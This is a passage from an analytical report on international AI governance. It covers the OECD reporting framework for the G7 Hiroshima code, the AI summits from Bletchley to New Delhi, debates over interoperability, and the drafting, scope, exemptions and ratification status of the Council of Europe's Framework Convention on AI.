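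The reports are also difficult to compare. The OECD said at the launch that companies could now offer "comparable information", but acknowledged in its own summary that comparability was sometimes limited, partly because participants ranged from leading AI companies to small teams working on regional language models. Participants strongly opposed any ranking, arguing that it could penalize honesty. This concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to an incident would look worse than one that hides it. But customers and regulators still need some way to compare developers if they want to know which is more careful.

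Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May 2026, addresses some of these complaints. It has separate questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications on top of them, and organisations that only deploy AI. It also covers AI agents and is easier for small firms to complete. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it by the launch, including Mistral AI, Cohere, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and NTT, which reported in the first round, were not on the launch list but could still submit later. The OECD set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next review.

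A scheme for monitoring the developers of the most advanced AI has thus become a general one for organisations that use AI. The separate questions should make it easier to compare similar organisations. But more reports won't provide much information about the dangers the code lists, such as models that can help build weapons, because organisations like schools don't release such models.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

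A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England two days after the G7 published the code. There, 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed on a declaration about the risks of the most capable models. The declaration (AI Safety Summit, 2023) refers generally to "common principles and codes of conduct" but mentions neither the OECD Principles nor the G7 code.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two texts. The leaders of the EU and ten countries, all OECD Adherents, issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which supports putting the Hiroshima code into practice, welcomes the newly revised OECD Principles and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and stresses interoperability between governance frameworks. The following day, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda,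 issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It cites Bletchley and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but not the OECD Principles or the Hiroshima code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa report that China took part in the discussions but declined to sign.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final declaration. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed it, including China and India, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The UK government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that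 US Vice President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry.

Both countries endorsed the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China, Russia and Iran. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) recorded a rise from 88 endorsers to 91 within days. The list that the AI Impact Summit (2026) published with the text has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

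The New Delhi text refers to "existing international and other initiatives" without naming any earlier OECD, G7, UN or Council of Europe instrument. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Endorsers only "take note" of most of its projects, including a charter on access to AI. G20 ministers used the same phrase in 2019 for recommendations they didn't want to endorse. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. The United States and China could both accept the declaration without changing any policy, so their signatures are weak evidence that they agree about AI.

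### The argument over interoperability

The practical argument for interoperability is that it would reduce costs. A company that sells the same AI system in several countries may have to assess its risks several times, using different forms and vocabulary. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* compared existing frameworks and found that they all follow a similar process, although some elements differ. It argued that making the frameworks interoperable would save regulators and companies money.

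Part of the problem is terminology. The first step in managing risk is to work out where in a business problems are likely to occur. The OECD's interoperability framework calls this "Define", and its later due diligence guidance for companies calls it "Identify". The guidance also translates terms from other frameworks, such as "Map", used by the US standards agency NIST (OECD). A company that knows these are the same step can reuse its work. EU and US officials worked on shared AI terms in their Trade and Technology Council, and the OECD (2024) reported that its definitions informed the council's work.

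Frameworks with similar steps can still lead to different results. Both may call for a bank to check its lending software for bias but differ on how much bias is acceptable, or on whether the bank must withdraw software that fails. The savings depend on one regulator accepting an assessment done for another, which neither the Hiroshima code nor the revised Recommendation requires.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa are more optimistic. They found a high degree of interoperability between the code and the national frameworks of the G7 countries, and they argue that a voluntary code can have practical effects. Companies may follow it because they expect regulation, businesses can write it into contracts, and courts can consider it when deciding whether a developer was negligent. Governments can also build it into their laws. These routes are plausible, but the close match between the code and national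 policies is unsurprising, because G7 governments wrote both and the code explicitly lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also want the G7 to add a common vocabulary, stronger risk-management frameworks and ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress. Organisations in the first reporting round asked for a shared glossary too, which suggests that five years of agreed definitions had not given them common terms for the details.

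One objection is that vague agreement hides conflict. The G7 could agree on "a risk-based approach" because the phrase fits both the EU's binding duties and voluntary guidance elsewhere. The disagreement surfaces when a company asks whether a report it wrote for one government will satisfy another. Still, vague texts have some value as a first step if officials then settle the details. The reporting framework is the best example so far, since it turned 11 broad actions into questions that organisations answered.

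Critics can also argue that voluntary texts displace law, because a government under pressure to regulate can cite the code and a company can cite its report. The G7 intended the code as a stopgap "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, but set no date for replacing it. The EU and California both passed binding AI laws after the code appeared, so it hasn't prevented legislation everywhere. It is hard to establish whether the code has weakened or delayed laws elsewhere, because nobody can observe the laws governments would otherwise have written.

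The objection about who took part is easier to check. Seven countries and the EU wrote the Hiroshima code. By May 2024 a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions supported the process, but they joined after the text was finished, and most were OECD members. Egypt was the OECD's only African Adherent at the end of 2023, and no African or Latin American leader signed the Seoul Declaration. About half of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text had not accepted the OECD Recommendation when it was revised in 2024.

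Habuka and Socol de la Osa see the G7's small membership as an advantage, because a group of democracies can defend human rights and the rule of law in a way that a body with non-democratic members can't. The New Delhi declaration offers some support for this argument, since far more countries endorsed it because it required very little of them. But if G7 members build the code's 11 actions into their laws or contracts, a developer in Nairobi or Dhaka that wants to sell to them will have to comply with rules its government didn't help write.

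## 2024 to 2026: the Council of Europe treaty and what its parties must do

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI, written so that it could bind governments on several continents. The OECD Principles and the Hiroshima code, by contrast, are voluntary, and the AI Act is the law of a single bloc. The treaty uses the OECD's definition of an AI system almost unchanged, but lets each government decide how far the obligations extend to private companies.

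### Five years of drafting

The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, called for a study of a possible legal framework in May 2019, a few days before the OECD adopted its Principles. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) describes the work of the two committees that followed. The Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) published a feasibility study in December 2020 and proposed elements for a legal framework a year later. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text in ten plenary sessions between spring 2022 and March 2024.

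CAHAI's study considered what type of treaty to write. An ordinary convention imposes fairly specific obligations and can give rights directly to people. A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves governments a lot of freedom in how to apply them. The study listed three advantages of a framework: it was too early for detailed rules, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to be bound.

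The Council of Europe wanted members from outside Europe, so it opened the negotiations to the EU and 11 observer states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), the official commentary published with the treaty (not to be confused with the OECD's Explanatory Memorandum), records that 68 representatives of civil society and industry also took part as observers.

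The drafting group's meetings were confidential, however. When Stoyanova asked for the negotiating records in 2025, the secretariat replied that the states' positions were not public. This is normal for the Council of Europe, which in 1965 rejected a proposal to publish such records and issues explanatory reports instead. Outsiders mostly have to reconstruct the negotiations from four published drafts.

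### What the drafters borrowed

According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters took into account the OECD Recommendation, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, the Hiroshima principles and code, the AI Act, and several earlier Council of Europe texts. They also drew inspiration from the Bletchley Declaration and two G7 leaders' statements. This list is weak evidence that the drafters borrowed from these texts, since they could have considered a text without using it. For example, the treaty has no equivalent of the Hiroshima code's instructions on protecting model weights.

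The treaty applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, and its Explanatory Report gives eight examples inspired by OECD work: planning and design, data collection and processing, development, testing, supply, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The drafters kept this list out of the treaty because the stages may change with the technology. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt, but once a developer makes a system available, its design and development should in principle comply too.

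The definition of an AI system took longer to settle. In January 2023, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) defined one as an algorithmic system that performs functions people associate with human intelligence. In July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped the comparison with human intelligence, but its definition was very broad. It would arguably have covered a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by their average exam mark, since averaging is a mathematical technique and the ranking assists a human decision.

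The Council of Europe (2023) put the OECD's new definition into the next draft of the treaty, published on 18 December, less than six weeks after the OECD approved the definition.

| Text | AI system | Private companies | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Performs functions associated with human intelligence, and assists or replaces human judgment | Covered, like public bodies | No general exemption, but national defence excluded |
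| July 2023 | Generates content, or assists or replaces human decision-making | Not mentioned separately | Exceptions to the principles only where existing law already allows them |
| December 2023 | OECD definition | Three competing options | Four competing options |
| Final treaty, 2024 | OECD definition | Each government chooses how to address the risks | Exempt, and national defence excluded |

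The final treaty keeps both sentences of the OECD's definition, including the separate one on autonomy and adaptiveness that the EU folded into its main sentence. The drafters spelled out "artificial intelligence" and changed "can influence" to "may influence", but altered little else. The treaty is therefore closer to the OECD's text than the AI Act is. In the Explanatory Report, the drafters praise the OECD's work and argue that common terms will help governments apply several AI instruments coherently in national law.

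But the drafters also borrowed from the EU. The treaty's Explanatory Report contrasts AI with simpler software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", the wording of recital 12 of the AI Act. The same paragraph refers readers to the OECD's Explanatory Memorandum, which counts game-playing systems as AI. So the Explanatory Report supports both sides of the disagreement about the chess program.

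The treaty covers only systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so chess itself hardly matters here. But the same uncertainty affects older statistical software that banks use to assess borrowers, which could easily interfere with someone's rights. Governments may specify the definition further in their own law, but according to the Explanatory Report they should do so "without limiting its scope".

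### What governments must do

The treaty places its duties on governments. They must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with their existing human rights obligations, and take measures to stop people from using AI to undermine courts and democratic institutions. They must also apply seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation.

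Most of these are familiar from the OECD Principles, but the treaty goes further on remedies and oversight. Rotenberg (2025), a member of both drafting committees, explains in a summary, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*, that governments must provide legal remedies for people whose human rights are violated through the use of AI, and set up independent oversight of compliance. They must also assess whether any uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, though the treaty itself, unlike the AI Act, doesn't ban any. Government representatives will meet as a Conference of the Parties to review how well governments are implementing the treaty.

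Governments have a lot of freedom in how they implement the treaty. It repeatedly requires them to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can be enough. Guidance and other non-binding measures can count too. According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights.

Earlier drafts of the treaty were more specific. The January 2023 text gave people a right to human review of AI decisions that affect human rights, and a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system. By July, drafters had removed the right to human review. The right to know became a duty on governments to have people notified, and the text no longer called it a right.

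Stoyanova accepts that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but argues that abstract obligations aren't necessarily weak. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. If a welfare agency used an algorithm to cut someone's benefits, the judges could use the AI treaty's principles to decide what the agency's existing duties required. This interpretive use may be the treaty's most practical effect in Europe, but it would not help anyone in the United States, Canada or Japan, where the court has no jurisdiction.

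### How the treaty applies to companies

Judging by the drafts, private companies were one of the hardest subjects to agree on. In December 2023 the negotiators still had three options. The first applied the treaty to everybody. The second applied it to public authorities and had governments take "appropriate steps" on the private sector. The third covered everybody but let governments deal with private-sector risks "progressively". The final Article 3 is closest to the second option and adds a public declaration.

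The treaty applies in full to an AI system that decides who gets loans if a public authority runs it or a company runs it on the authority's behalf, for instance under a contract. A ministry therefore can't avoid its duties by outsourcing the work.

If a private bank uses the system for its own customers, Article 3(1)(b) applies instead. The government must "address risks and impacts" from the bank's activities in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". When it signs or ratifies, it must declare which approach it will take, and it can amend the declaration at any time.

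The Explanatory Report allows those other measures to be voluntary. A government could therefore try to meet a binding duty by issuing a voluntary code for banks, as long as it also respects its other human rights obligations. The drafters expected governments that take this route to develop their approaches over time, but set no deadline.

Only three signatories had made declarations by October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl.

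Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. A Norwegian bank should therefore expect rules on matters like transparency, discrimination and remedies. Norway did not specify in its one-sentence declaration which laws would contain these rules, and it may rely on existing ones.

The EU also chose to apply the obligations to companies, but through the AI Act. It added that other EU laws may contribute. A bank in the EU would follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Because EU negotiators had agreed on the Act before the treaty was finished, the EU could ratify without writing a new law for companies.

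This arrangement may leave a gap. If the European Commission's guidelines do exclude logistic regression from the Act, a bank's use of it would fall outside the law through which the EU applies the treaty to companies. The EU would then have to show either that the treaty doesn't cover such software or that other laws, such as those on data protection, fill the gap.

In its declaration, Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but didn't name any. A Ukrainian bank can't tell from the declaration whether to expect a statute, guidance from a regulator or a voluntary code.

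Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two options, because governments can choose their methods under both. Norway and Ukraine could end up with the same rules for banks, but their commitments differ. Other governments could ask Norway how it applies each of the treaty's main obligations to companies, whereas Ukraine only has to show that it has addressed the risks.

### The national security exemption

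Governments don't have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a contractor carries them out. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all, which the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes from the organisation's remit.

The national security exemption depends on what the system is used for. The treaty applies when police use facial recognition to find a burglar, but probably not when a security service uses the same software to track a suspected spy. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake, but Article 3 doesn't define national security or assign anyone to check a government's claim to the exemption.

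The wording also became looser in the final months. Three of the four options in the December 2023 draft referred to "essential" national security interests, and all three exempted activities only "if" they complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". A government could argue that compliance is now an expectation rather than a condition of the exemption. It would still have to obey other human rights treaties, many of which cover national security.

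### Was the flexibility worth it?

Civil society groups objected to this approach during the negotiations. *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), published by ECNL, a non-profit law centre that represented NGOs in the CAI, summarises a joint statement from July 2023. The groups called for a broad scope and no blanket exemptions for national defence or national security. In the copy published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, they also argued that the treaty should not reformulate established rights "as mere principles". The negotiators still excluded defence and exempted national security.

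Stoyanova reports that some critics blamed the United States for weakening the safeguards and excluding civil society from the drafting. The published drafts show that the safeguards became weaker, but not who was responsible. Because the meetings were confidential, it is hard for critics to prove the accusation or for the negotiators to rebut it.

The best argument for the negotiators' approach is still the one in CAHAI's 2020 study, that more states would accept a flexible treaty. Five of the 11 observer states have signed (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and the other six, including Australia and Mexico, have not. We cannot know whether the five would have refused a stricter text, but the US State Department's praise for the treaty is a hint that the United States might have. In a passage Rotenberg quotes, the department welcomed a baseline for "rights-respecting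 AI activities by governments" and did not mention companies.

If flexibility did win those signatures, the critics lost something definite in return for an uncertain gain, because signing alone doesn't bind a government to the treaty's obligations.

### One ratification so far

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, the five observers and the EU. The last four to sign, between December 2025 and June 2026, were Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania.

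Other totals can be correct, depending on how the EU is counted. Rotenberg gives 37 signatories for January 2025 by counting all 27 EU countries individually. A Council of Europe leaflet from 2026 says the 21 signatories include every G7 member, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature.

The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the treaty. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU completed ratification on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five, and at least four more are needed. The treaty would take effect roughly three months after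 the last of these. Until then it doesn't bind even the EU, although the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the treaty's "first Party".

Switzerland may be among the next to ratify, as its path to ratification was on the agenda of a conference in Zurich in September 2026. The United States looks less likely to do so. The State Department supported the treaty in 2024, but five months after the United States signed, JD Vance warned the Paris summit against too much regulation, so that earlier support is a poor guide to the current US position.

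A slow start for the AI treaty would not be unusual. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty opened for signature in 1981 and took effect in 1985. According to Rotenberg, all 46 members and nine other states have since ratified it.

Some websites wrongly report that the AI treaty is in force. According to an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified it and it would take effect on 1 November 2025. Almost a year after that date, the Dutch database showed no ratification by any of the three, and France had not signed separately. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office publishes the official list of ratifications, where later ones can be checked.
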